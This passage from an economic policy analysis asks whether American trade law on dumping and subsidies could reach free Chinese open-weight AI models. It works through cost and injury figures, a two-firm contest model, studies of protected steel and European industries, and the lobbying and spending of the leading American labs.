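Even if a download counted as merchandise and publishing it counted as a sale, the dumping margin on DeepSeek's weights would be zero, because they are free in both Shanghai and Chicago. The margin on paid access might also be small, because prices in China are low too. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) describes a deepening price war there, with companies offering discounts to win market share.

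Commerce can also construct a normal value from the cost of producing the item, plus overheads and a profit. Because it treats China as a nonmarket economy, it usually values a Chinese producer's labor, power and materials at prices from a comparable market economy instead of the prices the producer paid.

A dumping calculation could start from DeepSeek's paper on V3, in which the company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million. Spread over a hypothetical 10 million downloads, that is about $0.56 each before overheads and profit. If Commerce decided that a fair rent was $4 an hour, the cost per download would be $1.12.

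This figure covers only chip rental, not salaries, and it also excludes the earlier research and trial runs. Nobody outside the company knows the full cost, so for illustration the table uses a hundred times this figure. For downloads, it uses both 10 million and the more than 700 million that Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports for Alibaba's whole family of Qwen models.

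| Cost to recover | Over 10 million downloads | Over 700 million downloads |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million (final run only) | $0.56 | $0.008 |
| $557.6 million (hypothetical full cost) | $55.76 | $0.80 |

The highest margin in the table is 7,000 times the lowest. It would also shrink each time someone downloaded another copy, so a duty that was correct when set would later be too high.

Downloads are a poor unit because a hobbyist who tries a model for an afternoon counts as much as a cloud company that serves it to a million people. American labs charge by the token, so cost per token is a fairer comparison. If V3 handled a trillion tokens a week for a year, the final training run would cost about 11 cents per million tokens, compared with the $8 Anthropic charges per million input tokens for Fable 5.2. Using the hypothetical full cost, the figure would be almost $11.

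Low prices can also come from low costs, which no trade law forbids. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of training leading Chinese models at roughly a tenth of what their overseas rivals spend. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, attributes the low token prices partly to efficient use of computing power. American officials believe distillation accounts for some of the saving, but distillation isn't a subsidy, so labs that object to it would need a different kind of claim.

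### Signs of injury

Harm to American labs would be easier to show than a dumping margin. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and that Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. The International Trade Commission looks for such price cuts and abandoned increases as evidence of harm. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) reports that even after OpenAI's cut, DeepSeek's new V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than Luna and scored only one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

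Usage figures suggest the same thing. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter in July 2026 (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026), and the three most used models there in October were all Chinese (何, *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張*, 2026). OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the damage across the whole market.

In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel, an AI start-up founder who himself builds on Chinese models, asks why anyone would spend billions on training when a better model might appear tomorrow for free. He compares free models to the subsidized manufacturing that undercut American factories, "whether intentional or not".

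The commission would have to separate this harm from the effects of cheaper computing and of price cuts by Meta and SpaceX. The labs' rapid growth would not by itself defeat the claim, because since 2015 American law has barred the commission from ruling out injury merely because an industry is profitable. Getting the complaint accepted may be harder, because its supporters must account for more than half of the output of the American producers that take a position. Nvidia makes open-weight models but wants Chinese ones to stay available, and OpenAI signed the industry letter. If Anthropic wanted allies for a complaint, it might not find enough.

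### State support, lab by lab

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China wrote in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing. They also quoted an order from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". The order shows that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread, but it is not a subsidy. The losses alone don't show a subsidy either, since private investors pay for losses at American labs.

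Zhipu has the clearest links to the state. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes it as state-backed and newly rich from a share sale that raised billions of dollars. American law treats a government's purchase of shares as a subsidy only if a private investor would not have bought them on the same terms. If state funds bought Zhipu's shares at the price everyone else paid, the purchase would not count as a subsidy that duties could offset.

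DeepSeek gets private money from its hedge fund, though the company may also have received public support. Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of its other businesses. Sharma sees the free models as a way to bring customers to Alibaba's cloud service, where AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on new infrastructure.

Moonshot earns money from its own service, and its revenue from developers has reportedly tripled since K3 came out. It also trains on computing power it rents abroad, where Chinese vouchers and cheap Chinese electricity presumably help it little.

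Vouchers are the easiest kind of support to quantify. If a city had paid 30% of the computing bill for V3, the subsidy would be about $1.67 million, or 17 cents for each of 10 million downloads. Whether Commerce could offset it would depend on who else was eligible, because a voucher for AI companies is a specific subsidy, while one for any small business probably is not. Likewise, China has plenty of electricity, and a low price that every factory pays is not a specific subsidy. In 2025, some Chinese provinces reportedly cut power bills by up to half, but only for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Much of that discount may have covered the extra electricity those chips need.

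It is fair to call the sector "state-subsidized," but the public evidence doesn't show how much of any lab's price the state covers, or whether subsidies explain K3's price. The committees may have better figures for individual companies.

Labs also have commercial reasons to give models away. Shao and Graylin reject the dumping charge, arguing that American chip controls pushed Chinese labs toward open weights, which let a lab gain a worldwide reputation while foreign cloud companies serve its users. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that publishing K3's weights may have been practical for Moonshot because it was short of capacity.

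Shao and Graylin are less convincing when they say that open models make money because users pay companies such as Fireworks to run them. Those companies keep the money unless the license requires them to share it with the lab that trained the model, as Moonshot's can. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), written for Congress, leaves open whether China's approach is a strategic choice or an adaptation to necessity.

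### How a lab could recover its losses

A lab can't raise the price of weights that anyone can already run and host, so it has to recover its losses by charging for something else.

Sharma gives the best account of what that could be. Like the House committees, she thinks customers will need the next release, which the lab can keep closed or offer on stricter terms. The lab can also sell the cloud service or the chips that the model runs best on. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. The House committees quote Chinese researchers at a state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

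How much a lab could recover this way depends on what it costs its customers to leave. Suppose it spends $500 million on free models and then closes the next one. A thousand companies have built products on the free versions, and moving to another developer's model would cost each of them $300,000. The lab can overcharge each company by about $300,000 before it leaves, which brings in $300 million and doesn't cover the loss. With 5,000 such companies, it could bring in $1.5 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

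Sharma thinks today's dependence on Chinese models is shallow. She calls a government ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper". Porting a Chinese model to American chips takes days. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one Chinese model would take six months suggests that some customers can't switch as easily, but even they could keep using the old version and pay nothing.

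Moonshot would also risk losing customers to other Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, if it raised its prices. The labs would have to act together to keep prices up, and Beijing could arrange that. Vitamin C provides a precedent. In the early 2000s, Chinese companies that made much of the world's supply agreed to limit exports and raise prices. When American buyers sued, China's commerce ministry told the court that its rules had required the companies to do this.

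Even then, Chinese labs could charge monopoly prices only if American labs left the market or fell far behind, and Google and Meta can fund their models from advertising revenue indefinitely. A predatory-pricing suit would probably fail on this point. But the Chinese government might accept never recovering the money if other countries came to rely on Chinese technology, and competition law offers no remedy against a government that subsidizes models to gain influence rather than profit.

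### Steel and solar panels

GrowingDaniel cited steel as a precedent, and solar panels are the other common comparison. China makes more than half of the world's steel and over 80% of its solar panels, and the Chinese state has supported both industries heavily. In 2012 the United States imposed antidumping duties of about 18% to 250% on Chinese solar cells, along with countervailing duties of about 15%.

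The solar industry fits only part of his account. American and European manufacturers did go bankrupt, and most of the world now depends on China for panels, but the high prices he describes haven't followed. Panel prices fell by about half in 2023 because Chinese companies had built far more factories than the market needed. By 2025 Beijing was trying to stop its own manufacturers from selling below cost. Too many mills and record exports have pushed down steel prices in much the same way. The price war among Chinese AI companies looks more like these gluts than like the patient scheme GrowingDaniel describes.

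A steel mill has to buy ore and coal for every ton, so a government that subsidizes steel exports pays again with each shipment, whereas an AI lab pays to train a model once and each additional copy costs almost nothing. Giving away a model is therefore much more normal than giving away steel, but it also costs a government much less to undercut foreign rivals if it does want to hurt them.

Solar panels and open models also leave buyers in different positions. A buyer can use a solar panel for 25 years, whatever happens to the supplier. Model weights never wear out, but a company that competes on the quality of its AI may need a better model within months. Customs officers can also stop panels at the port, whereas model weights can be downloaded.

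### American free models and loss-making subscriptions

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) points out that American technology companies made giving products away a standard strategy. Google offered free email and Facebook a free social network, and both earned their money from advertising. Meta, Google and Nvidia now release open-weight models. *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (Gordon, 2025) reports that OpenAI released its own in August 2025, after many Chinese ones had come out. Meta's Llama license also has a restrictive clause, so Chinese companies aren't alone in attaching commercial conditions to their licenses.

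American labs have also sold some products below cost. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. A French lab could have complained that OpenAI was selling the service in Paris for less than it cost to provide. The complaint would have failed because antidumping law covers only goods, but the reasoning is the same as in the charge against Kimi. Under that law, it doesn't matter whether investors or a government pay for the losses.

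State money does matter under subsidy law, and it is the real difference between the two cases, though American labs receive some as well. Many American states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax. 何 reports that in November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees urged the Trump administration to open national computing resources to American companies that develop open-weight models, and to have federal agencies buy those models. Free computing for one industry would be a specific subsidy, just as a Chinese voucher is. But it would at least give American customers another cheap model, whereas a duty would make the existing ones more expensive.

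## Whether protection replaces innovation: a simple model and other industries

A duty on Chinese models, a ban on using them or a tighter limit on chips would weaken OpenAI and Anthropic's Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could respond by putting less effort into innovation or more, and protected firms in other industries have done both. A simple model of a contest between two firms helps explain why.

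### Raising a rival's costs

Economists use the term "rent seeking" for spending that wins a firm extra income through political favor instead of a better or cheaper product. A firm can do this by getting the government to raise a competitor's costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant firm might prefer raising a rival's costs to predatory pricing, which loses money at first. The dominant firm gains as soon as the rival charges more or sells less, even if the rival stays in business. It also doesn't need large cash reserves, since a measure such as a mandatory product standard can shut out competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

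The strategy pays if the price the firm can charge rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose a new rule adds $5 to the cost of each job that a cloud company runs on a Chinese model, and $1 to the cost of the same job at a closed lab. If the cloud companies pass on the $5, the closed lab can also raise its price by $5 and keep $4 of it. It gains less if the higher prices lead customers to use less AI.

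Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that this literature has traditionally looked at costs that grow with output. A mandatory safety test is mostly a fixed cost, so it would burden small labs the most.

Salop and Scheffman also list research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs. A lab that keeps releasing better models forces its competitors to spend more to keep up. Racing and lobbying can therefore serve the same purpose, and a firm may well do both.

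### A contest between two firms

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth V, such as the profit from having the best model for a year. Firm 1 puts in x1 units of research effort at a cost of c1 each, and firm 2 puts in x2 units at c2 each. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a lab that does 60% of the research has a 60% chance. Firm 1's expected profit is:

V × x1/(x1 + x2) − c1 × x1

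Firm 1 stops adding effort when one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs. Firm 2 does the same, which gives two conditions:

V × x2/(x1 + x2)² = c1

V × x1/(x1 + x2)² = c2

Dividing the first by the second gives x2/x1 = c1/c2, so total effort, x1 + x2, equals x1 × (c1 + c2)/c2. Substituting this into the second condition gives firm 1's effort:

x1 = V × c2/(c1 + c2)²

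Its chance of winning is c2/(c1 + c2).

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, both firms put in 25 units and have an even chance of winning. If the government then doubles firm 2's cost, for instance by restricting its chips, firm 1 cuts its effort to 22.2 units and its chance of winning rises to 67%. In this case, protection substitutes for racing. A ban that halved the prize for firm 2 alone would have the same effect, because firm 2's choice of effort depends on the ratio of its prize to its cost.

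The handicap raises firm 1's expected profit from 25 to 44.4. Firm 1 would therefore be willing to spend up to 19.4 lobbying for it, seven times what it saves on research.

| Situation | c1 | c2 | Prize | Firm 1's effort | Firm 2's effort | Firm 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Firm 2 handicapped | 1 | 2 | 100 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% |
| Firm 1 starts behind | 2 | 1 | 100 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33% |
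| The same, with firm 2 handicapped | 2 | 2 | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| Firm 2 handicapped and a larger prize | 1 | 2 | 120 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 67% |

### When a handicap makes the protected firm work harder

Firm 1 reduces its effort in the first case because the firms were evenly matched and the handicap makes firm 1 likely to win, so another unit of effort adds less to its chances. If firm 1's cost is 2 and firm 2's is 1, the same handicap makes their costs equal, and firm 1 raises its effort from 11.1 to 12.5. In general, each firm works hardest when their costs are equal.

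Suppose a Chinese lab's research would cost 1 per unit, the same as an American lab's, but distillation, here copying Claude's answers, cuts this to 0.5. The American lab puts in 22.2 units of effort. If the government or the American lab stops the copying, the costs are equal again and the American lab raises its effort to 25. If chip controls then double the Chinese lab's cost to 2, the American lab goes back to 22.2. Together, the two measures leave the American lab's effort where it started but double its chance of winning from 33% to 67%.

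Protection may also enlarge the prize. With costs of 1 and 2, firm 1's effort is two-ninths of the prize, so it exceeds the original 25 once the prize rises from 100 to more than 112.5, an increase of only 12.5%. If a leader's profit depends on how long its model stays ahead, stretching the lead from three months to four would increase the prize by about a third. Protection would then make the leader race harder.

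The handicap could also make the leader's research cheaper. If chips that the rival had been renting come back on the market and cut firm 1's cost to 0.9, firm 1 puts in 23.8 units instead of 22.2.

Adding a third firm can reverse the original result. Suppose two American labs and a Chinese one compete for a prize of 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. The same reasoning gives 22.2 units of effort per lab. If the Chinese lab's cost doubles, it stops competing, and each American lab raises its effort to 25 because it has a better chance of winning but still faces an equally strong rival. Total effort still falls from 66.7 to 50, because the Chinese lab no longer contributes any.

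### What the model leaves out

The model has one prize and one winner, while real labs share the market and compete again with every release. It also assumes that any firm can pay for the effort it wants. A lab that struggles to raise money might spend protected revenue on chips it could not otherwise afford, which would make protection more of a complement to innovation.

A lab that gives its model away may want a different prize, such as cloud customers or influence abroad for its government. A handicap that would make an ordinary firm give up might not stop a lab with a patient sponsor.

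The model counts all effort as research that advances capability, so it leaves out the possibility that a lab with a more secure lead would spend longer testing its models. It also doesn't show whether less effort is bad. In the first two-firm case, total effort falls from 50 to 33.3. Someone who fears a reckless race would welcome that, but someone waiting for new medicines would not. A government worried about Chinese military power might care mainly that firm 2's effort falls from 25 to 11.1, and accept a small drop in firm 1's.

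### Which firms seek protection

Steel is the classic American case. Lenway, Morck and Yeung (1996), in *Rent Seeking, Protectionism and Innovation in the American Steel Industry*, followed 130 steelmakers from 1977 to 1988, during which the government announced four sets of import barriers. They counted 36 companies as lobbyers because each had petitioned for protection, complained about foreign practices or testified for protection in Congress. The other 94 had done none of these.

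The lobbyers were larger and less profitable than the other companies, and had older plants. They spent 0.58% of their assets a year on research and development, compared with 0.86% at the others. But many of the others also made products besides steel, which may explain the difference. Among companies that made little besides steel, the lobbyers spent more, 0.49% compared with 0.26%.

Unlike these steelmakers, OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of their foreign rivals and growing quickly. A better comparison may be the successful Italian companies studied in *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023). *Connecting to Power* combined records of companies, workers, patents and local politicians from 1993 to 2014. Italian law lets local politicians keep ordinary jobs, and the study counted a company as connected if it employed a local politician. These politicians control many permits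 and licenses, so a connection can spare a company some of the bureaucracy that its competitors face.

In the working-paper version, which Akcigit and colleagues revised in 2020, only 4.5% of companies in the average industry were politically connected, but they accounted for about a third of employment. The largest company in a market typically employed more politicians and applied for fewer patents per hundred office workers than its direct competitors, a pattern the researchers call the "leadership paradox". The connections may not be the cause, because this is a correlation and large American companies also innovate less for their size.

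The researchers used close elections to better test cause and effect. They compared companies that employed a politician from a party that had narrowly won a local election with companies whose politician's party had narrowly lost. Luck largely decides such elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Employment grew about four percentage points faster at the companies on the winning side over the next year. Their productivity did not grow measurably faster, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points either way.

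These companies got bigger without getting detectably better, which is what critics of the AI labs fear. However, the election test measured productivity, not patents, and compared stronger connections with weaker ones. Giving an Italian company its permits sooner is also a different kind of help from cutting off the chip supply of an AI lab's foreign rival.

### What firms do once they have protection

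The most comprehensive steel barriers came in 1984, when Japan, South Korea and other countries agreed to limit their exports. In the days around the announcement, shares of steelmakers that lobbied beat the market by an average of 3.8%, while other steelmakers' shares beat it by 0.9%. From then until 1988, the firms that lobbied cut jobs by 6.3% a year while their average wage rose by 1.5% a year. Their chief executives' pay also grew faster than before.

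The effect on innovation is less clear. Steelmakers that stayed in the industry cut their research spending after 1984 by an average of about 0.2% of their assets. That is a large cut for companies that spent less than 1%, but it was not statistically significant. Lenway and colleagues have better evidence that companies that spent more on research were more likely to leave steelmaking, and 66 of the 94 non-lobbyers eventually left, compared with 14 of the 36 lobbyers. Protection can therefore make an industry less innovative by helping less innovative companies survive, even if no company cuts its research. The study can't show that protection caused these departures, since some of the companies that left were diversified and might have given up on steel anyway.

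Antidumping duties in Europe had a more encouraging result. *Heterogeneous responses of firms to trade protection* (Konings and Vandenbussche, 2008) studied about 4,800 companies in industries that had asked for duties between 1996 and 1998. The duties the European Commission granted averaged 27% and normally lasted five years. The paper compared the protected companies with those in industries whose requests had failed, and with similar companies in industries never involved in a case.

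Protection raised the average company's productivity by 2% to 8%, depending on the method. Protected companies employed about 2% fewer people, invested more and raised their research spending by about 0.1% of sales, though the research increase is only weakly statistically significant. Their productivity rose from 60% to 67% of that of companies that had never sought duties.

The average doesn't show a difference that matters for AI: companies far behind the most productive firm in their industry improved under protection, while those near the front got worse. For a company that started as the most productive in its industry, the estimates imply a loss of less than 1% compared with failed requests for protection, and about 10% compared with industries that had never been part of a case.

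This fits the contest model, in which a handicap on the rival encourages a firm that is behind and discourages one that is level or ahead. But productivity is not the same as innovation. A leading company's productivity may have fallen because its imported parts cost more or because foreign governments retaliated, and Konings and Vandenbussche had no import or export data to check this.

The steel companies that lobbied were weak too, and nothing suggests that protection made them more innovative. One possible reason is that they could expect more protection. Washington replaced or extended its steel barriers three times in seven years, whereas most of the European industries let their duties expire. When Konings and Vandenbussche added the few industries that had applied for an extension to their sample, the average productivity gain fell from 3.2% to 2.6%. A company that hopes to renew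 its protection has to show that imports are still hurting it, which gives it a reason to limit its recovery.

### What happens when competition increases

Other studies look instead at how more competition affects innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) used the patents of 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, and measured competition by an industry's profit margins after the cost of capital, with thinner margins indicating more competition.

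Innovation was highest at a moderate level of competition, where margins were about 5%. The fitted curve implies that an industry with 10% margins would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than at that peak, and one with no margin about 44% fewer. The result was similar when the researchers looked only at policy-driven changes in competition, such as privatizations under Margaret Thatcher and the opening of the European single market.

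Their explanation is that the effect of competition depends on how close firms are in technology. Two firms with equally good technology earn little while they compete on price, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A firm that is behind gains less from catching up if it would then face a price war. Protection should therefore reduce innovation among closely matched firms, but could increase it where competition is so fierce that lagging firms have stopped trying to catch up.

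In the model, easier copying can speed up innovation. A follower can sometimes catch up just by imitating the leader. When imitation is easier, every firm does less research of its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic would expect, but firms also spend more time level with each other, which is when they advance the technology. In one numerical case, where a leader can keep half its revenue as profit and level firms cannot collude at all, raising the rate of imitation from zero to 0.5 cuts each level firm's research by 38%, yet the best available technology advances 25% faster. The result depends on the assumption that a firm one step ahead stops innovating until another firm catches up, which may not fit AI well.

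The evidence for the curve is mixed. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalyzed the British data with different statistical methods and found the same rise and fall, but only by assuming, as the original study had, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He remained worried about how well patents measure innovation and margins measure competition. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, which would slightly favor protection.

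The growth of Chinese exports after 2001 looks like the closest precedent for Kimi K3. *Trade induced technical change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) studied companies in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. It isolated the effect of competition by using the removal of import quotas on particular products after China joined the World Trade Organization. The companies that faced the most Chinese competition innovated more. An earlier version of the paper estimated that Chinese competition explained about 15% of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007, partly because jobs moved to more advanced companies. Imports from rich countries had no such effect.

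They suggest that when a company's old product stops selling, the company can't easily get rid of the workers and equipment that made it, so putting them to work on something new costs less than before.

Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in an important check of the original study's patent results. After they corrected the errors, Chinese competition had no statistically significant relationship with patents. They also argue that the study biased its results by adding one to every company's patent count before taking logarithms, which it did to handle companies with no patents. In a summary for FREE Policy Briefs, they concluded that Chinese competition probably did not increase European innovation much, though they called for more research.

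David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that American industries facing more Chinese competition produced fewer patents, and that the companies in them spent less on research as their sales and profits fell. The decline was larger among companies that were already less profitable, much as the theory of discouraged followers predicts. If Campbell and Mau are right about Europe, the disagreement is mostly about whether Chinese competition reduced patents or had no effect on them, and neither answer supports the idea that it made companies innovate more.

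That only partly helps the AI labs' case. Many of those manufacturers were losing to factories with much lower wages, and no amount of research would have let them make the same goods as cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, can still sell a better model than Moonshot's, at least for a few months at a time.

### Which industries AI resembles

Fast progress makes AI very different from steel. A protected steelmaker can run an old mill profitably for decades, but a lab that stopped improving its models would lose most of its lead within months. European antidumping duties normally last five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. If Chinese models were banned, Anthropic would still have little room to slow development unless OpenAI and Google slowed down too.

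The effect of protection therefore depends heavily on how many labs are in the lead. Several American labs are closely matched, and in the British study competition encouraged innovation most when firms were in that position. Measures against Chinese labs would leave the American rivalry in place, as in the contest with three firms. Protection would be more likely to replace racing if one American lab pulled well ahead of the others, because the Chinese labs might then be the only rivals close enough to keep it working hard.

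The cost of training a new model could change the result in either direction. Suppose each firm must spend 20 to compete at all. With three equal labs, each earns 11.1 before that cost, so all three lose money and one will eventually have to leave. A handicap on the Chinese lab ensures that it is the one that leaves, and the two American labs then earn 25 each before the cost and work harder than before. This case is the most favorable to the labs' free-riding argument. With only one American lab and one Chinese lab, each would at first earn 25 and could cover the cost. The handicap would cut the Chinese lab's earnings to 11.1 and drive it out, leaving an American lab that could win the prize with almost no effort.

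It is hard to say where AI would fall on the British curve. A lab may charge several times what it costs to run its model and still lose money because of what it spends on developing the next one. The study's measure of competition would place that lab in an extremely competitive industry, where a little protection might help, even though its markup on each answer suggests that it already has a good deal of market power.

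The labs also sell all over the world, and an American ban or duty would shield them only at home. A customer in India or Germany could still choose Kimi, so the labs would have to keep improving to win that business, and the ban would add less to the prize. The most productive European companies gained nothing from duties, and Konings and Vandenbussche suggest a similar reason, that those companies probably exported much of what they made. Chip controls, however, weaken a Chinese lab's next model everywhere it is available, so they could change the leading labs' incentives more than a ban would.

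## What leading AI firms did while they sought protection

OpenAI and Anthropic could respond to protection from Chinese rivals in at least three ways. If protection replaces racing, their spending should have slowed and their releases become less frequent as they made progress in Washington. If protection adds to racing, their spending and releases should have sped up as they asked for more of it. If a more secure lead makes room for caution, they should have offered to hold back in return for protection, and then done so.

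### Spending, releases, prices and lobbying

The table's spending figures for Google and Meta are capital expenditure, taken from their accounts and forecasts they gave in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so for them the table gives capacity, plans, fundraising and contracts. OpenAI's finance chief published its capacity figures. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Cravath, covers the 2026 deals. Lobbying figures come from federal disclosures, and the last reports for 2026 are not due until January 2027. Prices are per million tokens of input and output.

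| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts of computing | No comparable figure | $52.5 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Spending, 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts of computing | $50 billion data-center plan | $91.4 billion | $72.2 billion |
| Spending, 2026 | $122 billion raised | Contracts for several gigawatts | $175–185 billion forecast | $115–135 billion forecast |
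| Release gap, 2024–25 | 4 months (GPT-4o to o1-preview) | 8 months (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7) | 10 months (Gemini 1.5 to 2.0) | 12 months (Llama 3 to Llama 4) |
| Release gap, 2025–26 | About 2 months (average, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6) | About 2 months (Opus 4.6 to 4.7) | 3 months (Gemini 3 to 3.1) | 3 months (Muse Spark to its July model) |
| Price of a leading model, 2024 | $5 / $15 (GPT-4o) | $15 / $75 (Claude 3 Opus) | $3.50 / $10.50 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Free weights (Llama 3) |
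| Price of a leading model, 2026 | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $8 / $40 (Fable 5.2) | $2 / $12 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Not on general sale at first (Muse Spark) |
| Lobbying, 2024 | $1.8 million | $0.7 million | Roughly $15 million | $24.4 million |
| Lobbying, 2025 | $3.0 million | $3.1 million | Roughly $15 million | $26.3 million |

The leading firms appear to have kept expanding while they sought protection. If the forecasts hold, Google and Meta will have more than tripled their capital spending in two years. OpenAI tripled its computing capacity in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic signed a deal to use all the computing power at Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor SpaceX, according to AI Law Wiki's *News May 7 2026* (2026). The spending rows overlap a little because Google rents some of what it builds to Anthropic.

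The firms also released models faster. OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models on the same day in February 2026, according to a news story listed by Cravath (2026). But counting versions is a poor way to measure progress, because part of the speed-up comes from firms releasing smaller improvements more often. The step from Gemini 3 to 3.1, for example, was smaller than the one from 1.5 to 2.0.

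Prices are harder to interpret because OpenAI's flagship became more expensive while Anthropic's became cheaper, and all the newer models can do far more per token. Few of the price cuts in the second half of 2026 would make sense if protection had already weakened competition.

Google asked for much less protection, yet its spending grew about as quickly as Meta's, and the gaps between its releases shrank as Anthropic's did. Seeking protection doesn't seem to be related to how hard a firm raced.

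### What a few million dollars can buy

Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about 2,700 times its lobbying budget, and Google's was about 6,000 times its own. OpenAI's lobbying budget that year would have bought 100 of Nvidia's H200 chips, at an assumed $30,000 each. Lobbying can't have noticeably reduced the money these firms had for research. If protection leads firms to race less, it must be by weakening their incentive to race, as in the contest model.

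A small lobbying budget can still be worth spending. If a restriction on Chinese models saved a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue from losing 0.5% of its sales, it would be worth $100 million a year, ignoring the cost of serving those customers. A $3 million campaign would then pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of getting the rule by more than three percentage points. A rule is worth more in a larger market, but the cost of lobbying for it depends mostly on what lawyers and lobbyists charge, and officials can't legally sell it for what it is worth to the firm. Economists call the puzzle of why political favors cost so little the Tullock paradox, after Gordon Tullock.

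The labs also had unpaid allies. Security agencies and members of Congress already wanted to restrict DeepSeek when OpenAI wrote to the White House. Chip controls also help every American lab, so each has some reason to leave the lobbying to the others.

Cheap lobbying often fails, however. Anthropic more than quadrupled its budget in 2025, and the government then allowed sales of the H200 to China.

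Lobbying disclosures are only a rough guide because they don't separate lobbying about Chinese rivals from lobbying about copyright, energy or state laws, and they leave out campaign money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation and chip controls. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee on the opposing side of the regulation debate. Anthropic's gift was several times what it spent on lobbying in 2025, and the couple's gift was several times what OpenAI spent.

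### Why the timing does not show cause

Spending and requests for protection rose together, but R1 could easily have driven both. The labs learned from R1 that a cheap rival could catch up within months, which gave them reason to ask for chip controls and to build a better model quickly. Customers were also buying much more AI, which gave firms another reason to spend. Firms sign contracts for chips and electricity years ahead, so some of the 2026 spending reflects decisions they made before R1. AI now writes much of the labs' code too, which would shorten the gap between releases regardless of US policy.

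A bigger problem is that the labs had received little of the protection they asked for. The rule on overseas data centers took effect only on November 19, 2026, and the earlier bans covered government work. The table therefore mostly describes firms that were asking for protection and provides little evidence of how they behave once they have it.

Their rivals were also raising money. Cravath (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation above $50 billion. A lab that expects a well-funded competitor has reason to keep spending even if chip controls are coming.

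The figures count against the simplest version of substitution, in which firms lobby instead of competing, but OpenAI might have spent even more if policymakers in Washington had ignored it.

### Asking the government to speed up building

OpenAI's own requests better show what it wanted protection for. On October 27, Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios about what he called the "electron gap" with China. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year, nearly double the American figure for 2024.

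The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their maximum output. Lehane's concern was still real for OpenAI, whose Stargate data-center project had nearly seven gigawatts planned and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

Lehane wanted the government to shorten environmental reviews and connect large data centers to the grid sooner. He also wanted it to pay for part of the expansion, with grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and a wider tax credit for chip factories that would also cover AI servers and data centers. That credit is worth 35% of the qualifying investment. If Congress extended it to the whole cost of a $10 billion data center, the owner would save $3.5 billion, which is more than a thousand times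 what OpenAI spent on lobbying that year.

These are subsidies for OpenAI and its suppliers rather than protection. But Lehane justified them with the same Chinese threat he had cited in March when he asked for restrictions on Chinese models, and he proposed some of the financing specifically to counter Chinese distortion of metal and chip-material markets. Asking for this much public money is awkward for OpenAI, which called DeepSeek "state-subsidized."

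A firm that wanted trade protection so it could slow its own development would have little use for 100 gigawatts of new power a year. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes American policy since 2022 as an effort both to help American labs build advanced AI first and to slow China down.

### Whether a protected lead buys time for safety

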